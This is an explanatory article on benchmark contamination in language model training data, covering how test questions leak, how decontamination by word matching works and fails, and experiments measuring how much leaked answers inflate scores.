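# Benchmark contamination in pretraining data, and whether crowd-sourced evaluation avoids it

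## What is benchmark contamination, and what is crowd-sourced evaluation?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes questions or answers from a test later used to evaluate it. A contaminated model can score well because it was trained on the test material, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions. In crowd-sourced evaluation, members of the public write their own prompts, read two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. Because users keep writing new prompts, this kind of evaluation seems to avoid contamination.

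### Why a test has to be unseen

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) represents a benchmark as a triple (X, Y, S): input prompts, expected outputs, and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each expected output is a letter from A to D, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. MMLU is a static benchmark, which means its questions stay the same after publication.

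Those 14,042 questions matter mainly because they stand in for all the similar questions a model might be asked later. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, defines generalisation error as the expected loss on a random future example. For a model f and a loss L, this is E[L(y, f(x))], and the usual estimate is the average loss over M test examples not used in training. The estimate is fair only if nothing about f depended on those M examples. The notes give a simple example of what goes wrong otherwise. A fitted straight line never does worse than a constant guess on its own training data, even if the data are random noise.

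Machine learning competitions follow this idea, but loosely. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, while practitioners put them on the internet for anyone to download. This did surprisingly little harm for years. For example, the ranking of image classifiers on ImageNet, the standard image benchmark of the 2010s, held up well on other datasets. Language models made public test sets a bigger problem because they train on the web, where the test sets are, and outside evaluators can't know or control what a given model was trained on.

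That reading happens in two stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples, human feedback, or rewards for correct answers in areas such as maths and code. Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, considered the later stage much the safer one, since its datasets are small and developers control them. That now looks optimistic. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzle benchmark word for word in a post-training dataset. (Olmo's developers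 have since fixed the error.)

### From exact copies to altered ones

Under the strictest definition, which Chen and colleagues call exact contamination, some item d belongs to both the training set and the test set, so D_train ∩ D_test is not empty. Anyone who holds both sets can check this by comparing strings, but the comparison can miss questions that reach the training data in other forms. An invented test item can serve as an example: "A ferry holds 18 cars and makes 7 crossings a day. On Tuesday two crossings ran half full and the rest ran full. How many cars did it carry?" The answer is 108, from five loads of 18 and two of 9.

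| Leaked form | What the training data contains | Does string comparison find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question word for word, on a worksheet without solutions | Yes, if it compares questions alone |
| Question with answer | The question word for word, then "108" | Yes |
| Rephrased | "A boat with room for 18 vehicles sails seven times daily. On Tuesday five sailings were full and two were half empty. How many vehicles travelled?", then "108" | No |
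| Translated | "Un ferry peut transporter 18 voitures et fait 7 traversées par jour…", then "108" | No |

A model that has seen only the question still has to do the arithmetic, but one that has also seen the answer can recall 108. For this reason, Xu and colleagues rank exposure to labels (the expected answers) as the most severe level of contamination, and they say it is also the easiest to detect. *DCR* (2025) defines question-only leakage as a training item d and a test item b whose similarity reaches a threshold, Sim(d, b) ≥ θ. Leakage with answers also requires the two labels to match. In the six multiple-choice benchmarks covered by *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), the answer often appeared next to the leaked question.

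The definition of contamination has to include similar copies of test questions as well as identical ones, because training on reworded copies can also raise a model's score. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, reworded the test questions of GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, until a search for shared runs of words no longer flagged them. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reworded questions, and its accuracy on the originals rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Because they deliberately trained the model on the reworded test set, the result is little evidence of how much a stray copy on the web would raise a score.

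Translated test data can also cause contamination. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, inflated scores on original benchmarks by overfitting models to translated test sets. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, mixed Arabic translations of MMLU items into the fine-tuning data of four small models. English accuracy rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral but only from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. They found no consistent gain on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage with each question, plausibly because a model that has the passage relies less on memory.

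Researchers disagree about how broadly to define contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) notes that the field has no unified definition, and Chen and colleagues report a debate over whether even reworded questions should count, since recall is hard to tell from reasoning. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) defines contamination broadly, including solution fragments and discussions of a question. *ConStat* (2024) instead defines it by its effect, inflated performance, and distinguishes cases by whether the inflation disappears on reworded questions, on new questions of the same kind, or only on other benchmarks for the same task.

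Spiesberger and colleagues define contamination very broadly. They count a training item as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. By that standard, Olmo 3's training data contains duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate is an ordinary function that does this. A human programmer who had learned from that function would not have cheated, so a definition this broad starts to count ordinary knowledge of the subject as contamination.

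*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls contamination "direct" if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, whatever the wording or language. All four versions of the ferry question meet this test. The list-flattening function probably does not, since programmers write such functions whether or not MBPP exists. The paper gives separate names to other leaks, including when a model is exposed to the documents behind a question or looks up answers during the test. Direct contamination, meaning benchmark questions or answers in the training data, verbatim or altered, matters most for judging evaluation on new prompts.

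### Tuning, saturation and faulty questions

Developers can prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, and they do not regard it as malpractice. It includes adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data, or choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores. They compared 56 base models and found that, with equal compute, those trained after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM-8K. The newer models' lead disappeared after every model was trained on the same additional data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM-8K.

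Memorisation of MMLU items would not explain that, because practice on other tests could hardly have taught those items to the older models. Another experiment also suggests that memorisation is not the explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

Papers use the term "contamination" inconsistently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "task contamination" for cases where a benchmark's practice examples, rather than its test items, appear in pretraining data. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 can complete the next by following a familiar pattern. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) extends the term to the gradual selection of methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark. Distinguishing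 tuning from contamination is useful because they need different remedies. New questions in a familiar format prevent a model from relying on memory of the old ones, but it still benefits from practice.

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the models being compared as well as the benchmark itself. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. (If they are indistinguishable but not close to that score, the benchmark has stagnated.) Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap, so it approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. If the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error is about 4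 points, because Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the test's size, 100, in the error term. The index is then roughly 0.78, in their "high" band. With the full 10,000 in the formula, it would be practically zero. The ranking of benchmarks stays fairly stable under such changes, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stays in the same band, so their main finding, that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated, depends considerably on this choice.

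Contamination can push a benchmark towards saturation, but so can models getting better at the task. Akhtar and colleagues note that when a valid benchmark is saturated, models have solved the task. A low score doesn't rule out contamination either, because leaked answers may have raised a model's score from 30% to 40%. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test sets slow saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence either way.

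Faulty questions are errors in the test itself. Suppose the ferry item's answer key gives 117 because its writer halved one crossing instead of two. A model that memorised the leaked key would then outscore one that worked out the correct answer. Faults and contamination can interact in this way, but a fault can also distort scores on a new question that has never leaked.

### Live questions and human votes

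Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A statistical model turns these votes into a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform to researchers, reports that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024.

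The same paper sorts benchmarks along two dimensions. One is the source of the questions, either a static dataset or a live supply that keeps arriving. The other is the standard of judgement: ground truth, meaning a reference answer or automatic test that decides whether a response is correct, or human preference, real or approximated. One familiar example of each combination:

| | Ground truth | Human preference |
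|---|---|---|
| **Static questions** | MMLU: fixed questions with an answer key | MT-Bench: fixed open-ended questions, with the model GPT-4 standing in for human judges |
| **Live questions** | Codeforces: new programming problems at each online contest, with automatic tests | Chatbot Arena: users' own prompts and votes |

The two dimensions are independent, though discussions of Arena tend to treat them as one. Codeforces has fresh questions but no voters, as does LiveBench, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a regularly updated benchmark with automated scoring. MT-Bench approximates human taste, but uses questions that anyone can download and train on.

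Chiang and colleagues identified three problems with static tests that have answer keys: the questions are not open-ended, the test sets can become contaminated over time, and many complex tasks have no definitive right answer. Using votes addresses the first and third problems. Addressing contamination requires new questions, regardless of who or what marks the answers.

Whether a test is live also depends on when the model was trained. A Codeforces problem is new to every model on the day of the contest, but afterwards it is on the web and can end up in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of 76% of a CodeForces test set in Olmo 3's training data. Their broad definition includes more than leaked copies, but contest problems plainly do not stay fresh for models trained later. An arena prompt, too, is fresh only for a model whose training data does not already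 contain it or a close variant. The question is therefore whether crowd-sourced evaluation avoids contamination, and what errors it introduces.

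## How do test questions get into training data?

Test questions get into training data in several ways, and keeping a benchmark private prevents only some of them. Benchmark tasks often come from web pages that models already train on. Once a benchmark is public, people copy it into repositories, papers and forums, and developers may turn it into new training data, sometimes by accident. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test.

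### Tasks built from public pages

A benchmark can be contaminated even if its questions are never published. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test with questions written from published case reports. A model trained on those reports may have learned the answers without seeing the questions. The researchers call this derivative contamination. In a related kind, which they call temporal contamination, the answer becomes public after the question is written but before the model's training cutoff. For example, asking a model to predict which gene causes a disease tests only recall if its training data already includes the discovery.

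SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, has this weakness because its tasks come from public code. As OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a fix. To pass, its code must satisfy hidden tests that failed before the original fix, and others that check that everything else still works. The programmers' fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution. Both the issue and the gold patch are on GitHub, and many AI developers train models on these projects.

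Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released a curated set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This became a standard measure of coding ability. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its reasons were that models had memorised some of the solutions and that many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests.

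### Memorised fixes and faulty tests

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. This was correct, and the code in the task predated the change.

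OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models could reproduce some of the material. Given a task's ID and part of its title, GPT-5.2 produced the gold patch, including the exact condition the programmers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind another fix and quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the corrected line of code.

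This is good evidence that models from three labs had seen some of the fixes. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorised, or how much of an 80% score came from memory. The examples also don't show where the models saw the fixes. A SWE-bench task ID includes the number of the original GitHub pull request (the proposed code change), so Gemini could have learned its answer from Django's public repository rather than from a copy of the benchmark. Keeping SWE-bench private would not have prevented that.

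To look for faulty tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. (OpenAI picked the 138 because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't carry over to the other 362.)

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail left out of the description. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One description covers a single bug in a maths function, but the tests cover three because the original programmers fixed all three together.

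Faults of this kind lower scores, but a model that remembers the gold patch can still pass the tests, because it knows to name the function `get_annotation`. If the 82 faulty tasks can't be passed without such knowledge or a lucky guess, a model that had never seen the fixes could score at most 83.6% without guessing. The best score was already close to that, so further gains on SWE-bench Verified would mostly reflect memory of the fixes.

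OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Its checks had found some contamination in that benchmark too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Leading models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

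OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one, and the final decision went to a researcher, who judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the total). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, which put the number at 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

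This second audit looked for faulty tasks, not contamination, and the faults it found can raise or lower scores. Some tests rejected correct fixes, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. A model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests, and others to good guesses about unstated requirements.

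Memorisation may also have raised the scores. Ganhotra points out that the developers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both acknowledged signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro in their launch notes. But the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% doesn't measure contamination, because models also got better at coding over those eight months and nobody has published how many of the passes relied on memorisation.

A company's internal benchmark can also leak through the material it was built from. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI trained jointly with the coding-tool company Cursor, came out on 8 July 2026, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house coding test, so the company left that score out of the announcement.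 It said the exact effect was unclear and did not specify whether the snapshot contained solutions to the tasks or only related code.

### Copies and rewritten questions

Once a benchmark is public, its authors have little control over where the questions go. Programmers copy test files into their own repositories, researchers reprint sample questions in papers, and students post exam questions online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that the exam questions behind the medical benchmarks MedQA and MedMCQA often turn up on exam-preparation sites, forums and social platforms. Some authors add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter out benchmark files, but the marker is lost when someone retypes a question.

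Developers have found such copies in their own data. Yang and colleagues cite Meta's finding that over 10% of MMLU's test questions were highly contaminated for Llama 2, and OpenAI's finding that 25% of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also dropped BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, from GPT-4's evaluation because parts of it had accidentally been included in the training set.

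Developers now train on some text written by language models, which can include reworded test questions. Yang and colleagues found rewritten versions of 21 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model. One of these problems is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca has the same exercise with a solution. This exercise is so common that the OpenAI model could have produced it without copying HumanEval, so counting matches isn't enough to distinguish copying from coincidence.

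The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium, paraphrased the training questions of 25 standard benchmarks in both languages to provide practice questions for the later part of pretraining. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the resulting dataset also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including some from its hardest part, GPQA Diamond.

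The team's software selected training data by the name "train". GPQA has no training questions, but the dataset site Hugging Face lists its entire test set under that name by default, so the software added those questions to the training data. It made the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the team used to evaluate the model.

Droste and colleagues had tracked benchmark scores during training and seen nothing unusual. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced, while the HumanEval score rose 18.3 points over the same period. The paraphrased dataset made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase, so any effect was spread out over training. Outsiders found the questions by reading the published dataset, and the consortium documented the incident in a revised report, which The Decoder covered in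 *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) on 24 July. The team then removed GPQA from its results. If the consortium had kept its data private, as most leading labs do, the error might never have become public.

Similar mistakes happen in post-training. The ZebraLogic puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data were in a set for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a question many times and receives a reward when its answer is correct. A test question in such a set can teach the model the answer even if the answer never appears in the text it reads. Olmo's developers reported scores on ZebraLogic, among other benchmarks.

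Even a benchmark's official training questions can leak its test questions. MATH, a set of competition problems, is split into training and test questions, and developers can legitimately train on the training questions. One test question is how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one training question is how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Yang and colleagues found near-copies like this in the training set for 79 test questions, or 1.6% of the test set.

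In GSM-8K, they also found a training problem and a test problem about family members' ages that differ mainly in the names and numbers. They leave open whether such pairs count as contamination. Angulo and colleagues would call this case distributional, because the training data contains the test problem's pattern but not the problem itself.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. Wang and colleagues studied this on six medical benchmarks using research agents, which search the web repeatedly before answering. They distinguished three levels of leakage: search results that point to likely sources of the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its context but not the answer, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

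In one study's main experiment, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. It got 97.5% right when it had found a page with the answer, compared with 84.4% when its searches had returned only links to likely sources. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

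Wang and colleagues estimate that these leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the estimate depends on their assumption that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. Anthropic also lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after checks flagged unintended solutions.

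An agent may also find answers without using the web. In coding tests, the files on the test machine sometimes include the project's later history, which contains the fix. Angulo and colleagues call all such leaks "acquired" and point out that the same model on the same benchmark may find the answers in one run and not in another. A benchmark's designers therefore can't guarantee in advance that a score is clean. Evaluators have to restrict the model's access and review the record of what it did. Angulo and colleagues checked 41 documents, including lab publications and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five kinds of leak (direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired).

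### Removing test questions by matching words

Developers try to keep test questions out of training data through decontamination. The usual method looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020. With the ferry question from earlier ("A ferry holds 18 cars and makes 7 crossings a day. On Tuesday two crossings ran half full and the rest ran full. How many cars did it carry?"), a simple version works as follows:

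1. Put the question in lower case and remove the punctuation, which leaves 29 words.
2. List every run of 13 words. The first is "a ferry holds 18 cars and makes 7 crossings a day on tuesday", the second starts at "ferry", and there are 29 − 13 + 1 = 17 in all.
3. Do the same for every other test question and store all the runs in a lookup table.
4. Go through the training data and check each run of 13 words against the table.
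5. If one matches, delete the passage or the whole document. If the model has already been trained, report its score again without the affected questions.

A bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI checked for overlap after training and compared the model's scores with and without the matching questions. For GPT-4, it checked for overlap by looking for shared runs of 50 characters.

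*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more recent version of the software, which samples n-grams at regular intervals and computes a contamination score for possible matches. The developers set the score threshold after reading many examples. For the base model, they concentrated on data used in the last stages of training, because earlier studies suggest that models memorise most strongly near the end.

Word matching is fast and catches exact copies well, but it misses copies with small edits. If "Tuesday" becomes "Monday" and the last "cars" becomes "vehicles" in the ferry question, the longest unchanged run is 12 words, so a 13-word filter finds nothing, although the answer is still 108. The fuller rewording given earlier ("A boat with room for 18 vehicles sails seven times daily…") shares at most two consecutive words with the original. The French version shares only "ferry" and the numbers.

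Matching shorter runs of text would catch more edited test questions but would also flag more uncontaminated text. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that a filter can wrongly match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

Their 2023 study was an early demonstration of the problem. They took questions from three MMLU subjects and tested whether different methods could tell reworded or translated copies from unrelated questions. They graded each method by its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 if the method catches nothing. Matching runs of ten words scored 0 on every reworded set and every Chinese translation. As with GSM-8K, they had reworded the questions until word matching failed, so these scores are weaker evidence against the method than they seem. They do show that such copies are easy to make.

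Other methods did better in the same test. One converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning, and looks for pairs with similar numbers. With a mainly English embedding model, this method scored at least 0.8 on reworded English but no more than 0.18 on Chinese. It also needs a similarity threshold, and no single threshold suited every subject. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the closest candidates and had GPT-4 decide whether each pair was the same question. This combination scored at least 0.94 on every set but is slower and more expensive than matching words.

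Spiesberger and colleagues tested decontamination on real training data rather than on questions reworded to evade detection. They reproduced several developers' methods and applied them to the "semantic duplicates" they had found in Olmo 3's data. The table shows the share of duplicate pairs each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
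| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Every method they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably make decontamination look worse than it is. Olmo's developers had already filtered some of the data, which would have removed many of the easy matches. Many of the duplicates are also ordinary code, like the list-flattening function, that no developer would want to delete. But the results show that a developer can run a standard filter, find almost nothing, and still have close equivalents of the test questions in the training data.

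After the GPQA incident, the Soofi S team began checking its training data for n-grams from its evaluation benchmarks. This filter has the same limitation, since it can easily miss paraphrased and translated questions like the ones in the team's dataset. The team also now checks each dataset against a list of approved training splits, based on the original publications, instead of trusting the label. This second safeguard is more likely to prevent a repeat.

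## How much does contamination raise a score?

The increase depends on how much of the test has leaked and how much better the model does on the leaked questions. If a fraction c of the questions has leaked, and the model's accuracy is a on the clean questions and b on the leaked ones, its score is (1 − c)a + cb. With a = 60%, b = 95% and c = 20%, that is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, which is 7 points too high.

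The inflation is c(b − a), so the same leak matters less for a better model. If the model could get 90% of the questions right without help, the leak would add only 1 point. (The formula assumes that leaked and clean questions are equally hard, and that training on the leaked ones doesn't help with the others.)

The hardest of these numbers to estimate is b. A model may have trained on a question without remembering the answer, so finding the question in the training data isn't enough to determine b. Researchers have therefore contaminated models on purpose to see what the models remember.

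### Copies of a maths test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). They mixed up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, into web text. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total amount of training text stayed the same. The models then wrote out solutions to the problems.

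Up to 10 copies of the test set made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them almost to the maximum. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much other text the models trained on. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 6.9 billion for the largest. One copy was therefore 0.02% of the largest model's training data, 10 copies were 0.2%, and 100 copies were 2%. For the smallest model, 100 copies were about 21%.

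Models this small can't do competition maths and scored close to zero without contamination, so in the formula a is about 0, c is 100%, and the score is b. The experiment is therefore a clean measure of recall, but it can't show how much a leak would help a model that can already solve most of the problems.

The models had memorised particular strings of text. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. In both cases, scores fell back to between 0% and 0.04%, however many copies the model had trained on. Such a model might answer 108 to the ferry question but fail if the ferry became a boat, or if it held 20 cars instead of 18.

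A score gives no credit for a half-remembered solution, so the researchers also measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts each token of the test set. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve relating loss to the computing power C used in training:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

The last term shrinks as C grows, so E(R) is the estimated loss with unlimited computing power. With no copies, E was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct next token. With 316 copies, E was 0.035, which corresponds to about 97%.

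Adding a single copy of the test to the training data was enough to bring almost every model's loss below 3.594, the estimated loss with unlimited computing power and clean text. That estimate extrapolates from five tiny models. The lower loss also didn't yet translate into higher scores, as models trained on one copy still solved almost none of the problems.

More fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Training on up to 16 times as much text made clean models better at predicting the test set, but made heavily contaminated ones worse. Extra text began to worsen predictions at about 32 copies of the test set for the 34-million-parameter models, but at only one copy for those with 93 million.

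Memorised solutions were also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At temperature 0 it never does. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved scores for models that had seen up to 10 copies, but divided them by about 40 for some that had seen 1,000. Small errors add up over a long solution, so a model with a 99% chance of producing each memorised token gets through 400 tokens without a mistake only about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰).

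### Answers that survive rewording

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found that leaked answers can still help a model after a task has been reworded. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task comes with an arbitrary key and four possible values, and a private list determines which value belongs to the key. For example, a task might ask for all records in the category assigned to key K-417, with the options amber, blue, green and red. Nothing in the task reveals the answer, so a model that hasn't seen the list has a 25% chance of guessing it.

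For each language, Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and one on the answers to the rest. For every task, one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't, so the gain can't be due to the leaked tasks being easier. Singh then repeated the test with reworded tasks, and with tasks in which the names of tables or data fields had changed.

| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain on original task | Gain when reworded | Gain with new names |
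|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 points | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 points | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 points | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 points | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All 12 gains are statistically significant, but they are small given that the training data included each answer 64 times (32 repeats in each of two formats). One likely reason is that Singh applied the fine-tuning at only 28% to 44% of its full strength. A different strength would probably have given different gains, so the experiment is better evidence that leaked answers raise scores than of how much they raise them.

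The two studies changed different things, so their results on rewording don't necessarily conflict. Singh's rewritten tasks still contain the key, which is all the model needs to recall the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the text that their models had learned to continue. Singh's models were also at least 20 times larger and had already had ordinary pretraining. The leaked answers made up 8% to 19% of the fine-tuning examples, with no later training to dilute their effect.

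Real benchmark questions have no such key, although an unusual name or set of numbers might work as one. Larger models can also connect different wordings of the same question, as did a 13-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained on reworded GSM-8K questions. The collapse Schaeffer and colleagues saw is therefore a poor guide to what a large model would do.

Training on leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that haven't leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on semantic duplicates of some of a benchmark's questions. Scores rose by up to 22 points both on those questions and on the benchmark's other questions, although the gains usually didn't extend to related benchmarks. In such cases, comparing leaked questions with clean ones from the same test would underestimate the inflation, because scores on the clean questions are inflated too.

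### Dilution and forgetting

It takes fewer copies to raise a score on a multiple-choice test than on MATH, because the model only has to prefer the right option rather than recite a whole solution. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) added questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, to the training data of small models. Some questions appeared four times and others up to 144 times, while 10,000 were left out for comparison. The table shows the models' accuracy after training on about 20 tokens per parameter.

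| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the benchmark questions in the training data raised scores by about 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the two largest. Bordt and colleagues estimate that one copy could add up to 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model, although a copy of 10,000 questions would be only 0.003% of its training data.

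Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it. The extra training can erase the effect of contamination. In one experiment, Bordt and colleagues added the questions early in the training of the smallest model and then continued with clean text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on ones it had never seen.

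Forgetting depended on the text being new. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the effect remained. Models retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, even better than when most came near the end.

Larger models also forget, but only after training on more text. The researchers took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3 with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of each of four benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose by 17 points. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, about 2 points of the gain remained.

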